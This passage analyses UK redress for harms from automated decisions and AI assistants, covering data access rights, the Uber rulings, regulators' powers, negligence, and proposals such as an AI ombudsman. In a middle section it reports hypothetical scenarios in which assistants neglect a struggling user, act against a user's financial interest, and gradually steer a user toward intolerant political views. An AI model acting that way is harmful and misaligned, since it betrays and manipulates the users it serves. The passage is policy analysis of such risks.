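Lawrence-Archer and Naik also argued that access rights were worth defending because people had used them successfully. In 2021 a customer of an online gambling site obtained records showing how gambling platforms had built detailed profiles of his behaviour and addiction. The records revealed a system for calculating the profit from "winning back" customers who had stopped gambling, and for tempting them with special offers. The national and international press covered his story. In another example, people discovered that public bodies had been using social media to compile profiles of their political views, in order to exclude them from events.

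These examples show that an access request can reveal hidden profiling, even when the organisation would rather not discuss it. Profiles are a favourable case, however, because they are themselves personal data. The gambling customer could see what the companies had recorded about him and draw his own conclusions, but the warehouse worker might receive a productivity score of 62 and still not know how it affected her shifts.

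The drivers' case is closer to hers. Lawrence-Archer and Naik wrote that in 2023 a group of UK gig economy workers won judgments reversing their "robo-firing", or dismissal by software. Drivers who worked mainly in the UK had sued Uber in Amsterdam because it ran its European business from there. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The decisions therefore counted as automated, and the court ordered Uber to explain them. A lower court in Amsterdam had ordered Uber to reinstate drivers in 2021, ruling by default because Uber had not defended the case. Uber then challenged that order. The two lawyers seem to have combined these rulings in their description.

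The appeal ruling is good evidence that explanation rights can work against a large company that claims its staff made the decision. It is weaker evidence about protection in the UK, because UK courts do not have to follow it and a warehouse worker with a British employer could not normally sue in Amsterdam. The App Drivers and Couriers Union also supported the drivers. Lawrence-Archer and Naik noted that gig workers use what they learn from access requests to organise and bargain collectively. Workers who compare their records may also find evidence of a pattern that none of them could have seen alone.

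### AI assistants and the standard of care

Lawrence-Archer returned to these problems in a second analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which he carried out with Lucie Audibert, according to a post by AWO. It supported the Institute's report on AI assistants, *The Regulation of Delegation*, published on 1 December 2025. The report dealt with assistants that hold fluent conversations, adapt to the user and take on roles such as therapist, lawyer or companion. Julia Smakman, who commissioned the analysis with her colleague Harry Farmer, described its four scenarios in Tech Policy Press:

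- A mental wellbeing assistant seems sympathetic but misses signs that a user is getting worse, and does not direct them to professional help. The user becomes dependent on it and withdraws from other people.
- A personal assistant manages a user's purchases and investments, and makes choices that are not in the user's financial interest.
- A legal advice assistant linked to a legal centre helps people on legal aid to draft responses about housing or benefits. Its advice is wrong, and they lose income or entitlements.
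- An AI companion discusses politics with a user and gradually reinforces one ideology, until the user's views become more intolerant.

An effective legal route to redress was difficult to find in all four scenarios. Some protections depend on thresholds that a product can avoid. For example, an assistant is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so one sold as "emotional support" probably escapes those rules. Other harms, such as a change in someone's political opinions, hardly fit existing law. A user harmed in this way may also be unlikely to complain, since he presumably agrees with his new opinions.

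According to the analysis, data rights give users only general information about how a company processes their data, not how the assistant operated in a specific case. Users of an assistant have one advantage over the mortgage applicant, because they can often keep the conversation. The legal aid client could show exactly what the assistant told her, but she would find it much harder to learn why it gave that answer, or whether the developer knew that it made such mistakes and could have prevented them.

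She might need that information to sue for negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the required standard, and that this caused her loss. The second element is difficult to prove because assistants are so new that nobody has settled what standard a careful developer should meet. Developers know that language models sometimes make up information, but a court might decide either that a careful developer would have prevented a particular fabrication or that no developer could reasonably have done so. Users may also weaken their cases by trusting the assistant too much, if the law expected them to take steps to limit their losses.

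The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that considers how English law applies to new technology, is more optimistic about the law itself. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to harm from AI, though it expects the result to depend heavily on the facts of each case. This is compatible with Lawrence-Archer and Audibert's analysis. A court could apply the ordinary rules to the legal aid client's claim and reach a sensible answer, but she would have to decide whether to sue without knowing the outcome and with little evidence about the developer's conduct.

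Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* explains that how far a provider's duty extends will depend heavily on what the provider said its chatbot could do. If a company sells an "intelligent assistant", a user can argue that the product should perform about as well as a human secretary. Makers of wellbeing assistants therefore have two reasons to make modest claims, which may keep the product outside the rules on medical devices and reduce what a court expects of it.

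Some descriptions of the overall result are stronger than others. AWO wrote of "a range of issues" and "real concerns about gaps in protection". The Institute's report, as quoted in Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*, concluded that the law of England and Wales provides "insufficient protection". MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quoted "no meaningful protection". AWO's wording is the safest to rely on, because the evidence comes from four hypothetical cases.

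### A right to the logic of a specific decision

In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed addressing part of this problem by giving people a right to more meaningful information about decisions and the systems behind them, including the logic of the specific decision made about them. The right would cover both partly and fully automated decisions. The Institute also wanted the government to reconsider the 2023 Bill's cuts to record-keeping, because people need records to use their rights. The Bill would have required records only for high-risk uses of data, and Reset had warned that a risk might become obvious only after the harm, when there would be no records to consult. The 2025 Act did not adopt this limit.

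Extending the right to partly automated decisions would probably make the most difference. The employee with the lateness warning could ask what the software had concluded and how much his manager had relied on it, and his employer could not avoid the question by pointing to the manager's review. Employers would then have to record how their staff used each recommendation, which would be a real burden for a small firm. Organisations that use software to detect fraud could also fairly argue for withholding some details, since a full explanation could teach people how to avoid it.

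The proposal would help the benefits claimant less. She could use a right to know the logic behind a decision only if the chatbot's advice counted as a decision, and she would first have to discover that the advice was wrong.

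## Getting a regulator, ombudsman or court to act

AWO's three remaining questions were about regulators and redress. The Ada Lovelace Institute published these answers:

| Person affected | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Is there a right to redress? | Is it practical to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Unlikely | Medium | Impractical |
| Mortgage applicant | Medium | Good | Practical |
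| Benefits claimant | Very unlikely | Medium | Practical |

The worker can claim under the UK GDPR and the Equality Act for some of the harms in her scenario, and employment law may help if her employer dismisses her. None of these laws covers a general decline in her working conditions. She would have to bring a UK GDPR claim in the civil courts. An employment tribunal could hear her other claims, but AWO noted that this depends on her employment status or on a characteristic protected by the Equality Act, such as race or disability.

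The mortgage applicant has similar rights and can also rely on the Financial Conduct Authority's rules. If the lender rejects her complaint, the Financial Ombudsman Service will consider it for free. The benefits claimant can use the Department for Work and Pensions' scheme for maladministration (poor administration that causes a loss) and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman.

Neither practical route comes from the UK GDPR. The Financial Ombudsman is part of financial regulation, and the benefits route is part of the general system for complaints about government. The worker has no equivalent, even if she works for a bank, because the Financial Ombudsman deals with a bank's customers, not its staff.

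"Practical" is a slightly generous grade for the claimant's options. AWO counted her right to appeal against benefit decisions, which doesn't help if the chatbot put her off applying. She also needs an MP to refer her complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, and the government can reject the ombudsman's recommendations. In December 2024 ministers refused to pay the compensation the ombudsman had recommended for women the same department had been too slow to tell about changes to their state pension age. Complaining is free and doesn't require a lawyer, but she could win and still receive no money. AWO warned that the department's scheme might not cover all her losses.

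### Powers, money and information

AWO thought it unrealistic to expect the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act, to protect people reliably from AI harms. It said they lacked the powers, resources and sources of information to do so, and that they "have not always made full use of the powers they have."

The complaint about powers is the weakest of these, at least for the ICO. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to stop using data unlawfully. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that the ICO's powers were sufficient (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He said the 2025 Act would also let it demand technical reports, at the provider's expense, and compel witnesses to give evidence. But neither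 regulator can approve or block an AI product before release. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, though Malcolm accepted that it had "no veto as such".

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said its difficulty with discriminatory AI was more a lack of capacity than of powers. Its budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions, while its duties have grown. She called this a 35% cut over ten years and expected only a small increase for the next financial year. The government had promised to discuss future needs with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had not done so with the EHRC.

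The ICO is better funded. It had about a thousand staff in 2024, and the government raised the fees that pay for most of its data protection work by about 30% in February 2025. Malcolm told the committee that the ICO could always do more with more money but worked within what it had. The ICO still has to cover every organisation in the country that uses personal data. The Financial Conduct Authority deals with one sector and has strong enforcement powers, which is why AWO gave the mortgage applicant a better grade for prevention.

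Lack of information may be the hardest problem to solve. The ICO learns about many problems from complaints, so a shift system that workers don't know about could run for years without the ICO finding out, however large its budget.

### The ICO's enforcement record

Critics of the ICO can point to how rarely it takes enforcement action. In 2021–22 it received more than 40,000 complaints but issued no enforcement notices under the GDPR and only four fines, worth £633,000 in total, according to the Open Rights Group's *DUA BILL*. For a more recent year, the campaign group counted eight UK GDPR enforcement actions against private organisations. Handley Gill (2025), a compliance consultancy, cited a freedom of information response in which the ICO said it had taken regulatory action on one of the 28,582 data protection complaints it had received in 2024 and concluded.

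The other complainants may still have got something. Many complaints are minor or mistaken, and the ICO can often settle a justified one by telling the organisation to hand over the data. It also starts its own investigations. But an employer deciding whether to take a risk with its shift software would reasonably conclude that one worker's complaint is very unlikely to lead to a penalty.

The ICO has sometimes acted firmly in cases close to AWO's scenarios. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and several related trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The company had not shown why it needed biometric data when identity cards or fobs would have worked. The order suggests that enforcement AWO calls "unlikely" is still possible. However, the law gives such biometric data special protection,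 so the ICO would find it harder to challenge a system that uses only hours and productivity figures.

AWO gave its lowest grade for prevention to the benefits scenario because of the ICO's lighter approach to public bodies. The ICO usually issues them with reprimands, which are public criticisms without legal force, and fines them only in the worst cases. Open Rights Group counted 28 reprimands to public bodies in a year, alongside one fine and two enforcement notices. In 2024 the ICO fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its whole workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without this approach.

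A sensible argument for this is that a fine on the Department for Work and Pensions would move money from one part of government to another, and might leave less for the people the department serves. The argument does not apply to enforcement notices, which can require a department to correct or stop using a faulty system without a fine. The ICO could issue more of these notices and keep its policy on fines.

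A regulator would also need to understand the system it was investigating. In July 2025, Ravi Naik of AWO asked the same committee whether a regulator looking at technology used in welfare could scrutinise it properly, or would simply defer to it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Stephenson later gave an example of what can go wrong. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, had used data to find people claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but 63% of those identified had not left permanently. Some had flown out and returned by land from the Republic of Ireland, so the records showed only their departure.

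### The regulators' case and the committee's verdict

Malcolm argued that data protection law had coped well with earlier technologies, and that the ICO was often most effective when it worked with developers before they finished a product. He saw no conflict between this work and the ICO's duty to consider economic growth. Early advice could prevent harm in ways that enforcement figures would not show. But it works best with companies that want to comply, and the employer in AWO's scenario may have bought its software from a developer that never spoke to the ICO.

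After an inquiry with ten public hearings, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, that gaps between regulators would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. This conflicts less with Malcolm's evidence than it appears to, because he was describing the ICO's powers over personal data, while the committee was also concerned with harms that have little to do with data and with AI systems that nobody has to test before their release.

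John Edwards resigned as Information Commissioner in June after a workplace investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *UK information commissioner John Edwards resigns after HR investigation* (2026). The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September, which moved the commissioner's legal powers from one person to a board of executive and non-executive members, according to Telecompaper's *UK data regulator transitions to new governance, opens new Manchester HQ*. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) announced on 26 November that the barrister Karon Monaghan would lead a review of the new body's culture, accountability and governance. A board may make enforcement depend less on one person's preferences, but the Commission has kept the ICO's powers, and someone who complains to it has no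 new right to a decision.

### What the regulator must do with a complaint

Someone who has complained to a controller without success can complain to the regulator for free. The regulator cannot award compensation, and the courts have given it wide discretion over how much to investigate.

The leading case is *Delo v Information Commissioner*. Ben Delo asked the payments company Wise for his personal data, and Wise withheld some of it. The ICO looked at the correspondence, decided that Wise had probably complied with the law and took no further action. Delo argued that the ICO had to decide properly whether his complaint was right. The Court of Appeal disagreed in October 2023, holding that the ICO must consider each complaint, investigate as far as it thinks appropriate and tell the person the outcome, but does not have to reach a final decision on whether anyone broke the law.

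This is understandable for a body that receives tens of thousands of complaints a year, since a full ruling on each would leave little time for anything else. But it makes things harder for someone complaining about an AI system. A regulator can often tell from a few letters whether a company has ignored an access request, but it needs more than that to judge whether software that assigns shifts treats workers unfairly. The cases that most need a proper investigation are therefore also the most work for the regulator.

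Challenging the regulator is also difficult. A tribunal can order the ICO to make progress with a complaint, but does not decide whether the ICO's conclusion was right. An individual who wants to contest the conclusion needs judicial review, a High Court procedure that the Open Rights Group's *DUA BILL AMENDMENTS HoC report stage* calls complex and expensive. Companies can challenge the ICO's decisions before the tribunal more cheaply, which the group considers unfair. There is some reason for the difference, because a company that appeals may be facing a large fine. A person whose complaint fails can also still sue the controller, though only if they can afford to.

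### Suing for compensation

The UK GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss and for distress, but claiming it can be expensive. If the worker has lost £600 in wages, she would probably use the small claims procedure, in which even a successful claimant usually cannot recover a lawyer's fees. She could either pay a lawyer more than the claim is worth or argue about automated decisions by herself. In larger cases, the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs, so a claimant with a modest income may be risking her savings.

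Stephenson described a real case of this kind, in which an Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He found it very hard to learn how to resolve the problem without going to court. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the driver could not have afforded the case without the EHRC's support. Uber Eats settled it in 2024. The driver's success shows that the law can work for someone with a strong claim and a public body's support, but the EHRC can support only a few such people on its frozen budget.

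*Lloyd v Google* made it much harder for large groups of claimants to share the cost of a case. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing it had allegedly tracked without their consent. He sought the same amount for each user, without showing how the tracking had affected any individual. In November 2021 the Supreme Court refused to let the claim go ahead. It held that people had to prove that the breach had caused them financial loss or distress, and that a court would need to know what Google had done with each person's data.

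The court applied an older data protection law, so a claimant could argue for a different result under the UK GDPR. The judges also left open another approach, in which one person asks the court to rule that a company broke the law, and the others then claim for their own losses. This might suit workers in a warehouse where the same software sets everyone's hours. But the first stage would bring no compensation, so commercial funders have little reason to pay for it, and the workers would probably need support from a union.

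### Claims and super-complaints by representative bodies

In March 2024, Lawrence-Archer and Naik proposed letting representative bodies bring claims and "super-complaints" on people's behalf, to avoid some of these problems and improve compliance with the law. In a super-complaint, an organisation asks a regulator to deal with a problem that affects many people. Approved consumer groups can already make super-complaints about financial services to the Financial Conduct Authority, which must respond within 90 days.

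A non-profit body can already act for someone who has authorised it. Article 80(2) of the GDPR lets countries also allow such bodies to act without anyone's authorisation, but the UK has not done so. That power would be particularly important for AI, because it would let a union that discovered a fault in a shift system complain without first finding a worker who knew she had been harmed and was willing to be named in a complaint about her employer.

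Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, introduced a bill for the same purpose, the UK Parliament's *Data Protection (Independent Complaint) Bill [HL]* (2020), which did not become law. The Open Data Institute's *DPDI Bill, Lords Committee Stage* (2024) supported an amendment to the 2023 Bill that would have brought Article 80(2) into force. The government had reviewed the question in 2021 and decided the case for new legislation was not strong enough. Businesses feared speculative claims, and insurers' and lawyers' fees can take much of what each person might receive.

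These objections are much stronger against claims for compensation than against super-complaints. A super-complaint takes no money from a company unless the regulator finds wrongdoing, and a legal deadline for a reasoned reply would make it harder for the regulator to put a difficult case aside. A super-complaint could not make the regulator enforce the law, and it would not compensate the worker for her lost wages. It would still address AWO's point about missing information with fairly little burden. The 2025 Act introduced neither proposal.

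### An AI ombudsman

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government to explore an AI ombudsman for areas that have no ombudsman. It would give citizens, consumers and workers a single place to complain, and would send the right regulator any case it could not resolve. The government would also learn what kinds of harm people were experiencing. The Institute suggested a pilot, which it thought would be fairly cheap.

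The worker would benefit most, because she has no practical route to redress now. As well as offering a cheap way to apply the law, the Financial Ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. An AI ombudsman with similar powers could require an employer to fix an unpredictable rota even if no law clearly prohibited it.

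The Institute did not say that its ombudsman would have such powers. It gave the ombudsman a mandate to represent the individual, whereas ombudsmen usually judge disputes impartially. Employers would be unlikely to accept binding decisions from a body that represented the other side. The ombudsman would also need to understand fields as different as employment and policing. People would still have to suspect that AI was involved to know where to complain, and a worker whose manager cut her hours unfairly without using software could not use the service. A general employment ombudsman might better serve workers treated unfairly with or without AI, though it would cost far more than a pilot.

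The government has not set up an AI ombudsman. The nearest recent proposal is in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which calls for an independent AI regulator to act as the central point of contact for concerns about AI. That would help people who do not know where to go, but a point of contact would not necessarily decide disputes or award compensation.

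### Larger budgets or a new regulator

The Institute also asked the government to increase regulators' funding substantially. It pointed out that regulating fields such as civil aviation and nuclear power costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and argued that regulating AI would need similar funding. More money would clearly help the EHRC, which could support more people like the Uber Eats driver. It is less certain that it would help the ICO, because AWO criticised the ICO partly for not fully using the powers it had. A larger budget would not by itself change the ICO's policy on public bodies or make it issue more enforcement notices.

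According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the committee's new regulator would have powers the ICO lacks, including the power to take AI systems off the market. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. This would do more to prevent harm than any of the other proposals, and it would not depend on the worker finding out what had happened to her.

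Stephenson was more cautious in February. She said AI is not one thing, and that the government should first fund the existing regulators properly and help them work together. Computer Weekly reported that at least 13 UK regulators already deal with AI in some way. Another could add to the confusion unless Parliament clearly divided the work between them. Her approach would be quicker, but it would largely leave the gap in AWO's workplace scenario because no existing regulator is responsible for working conditions as a whole.

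The government had two months to respond to the committee, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), the UK Government separately asked whether AI means data law needs more guidance, limited changes or fundamental reform. This call for evidence, which closed on 9 September, invited submissions about harm to individuals but gave much of its attention to rules that may discourage businesses from using AI.
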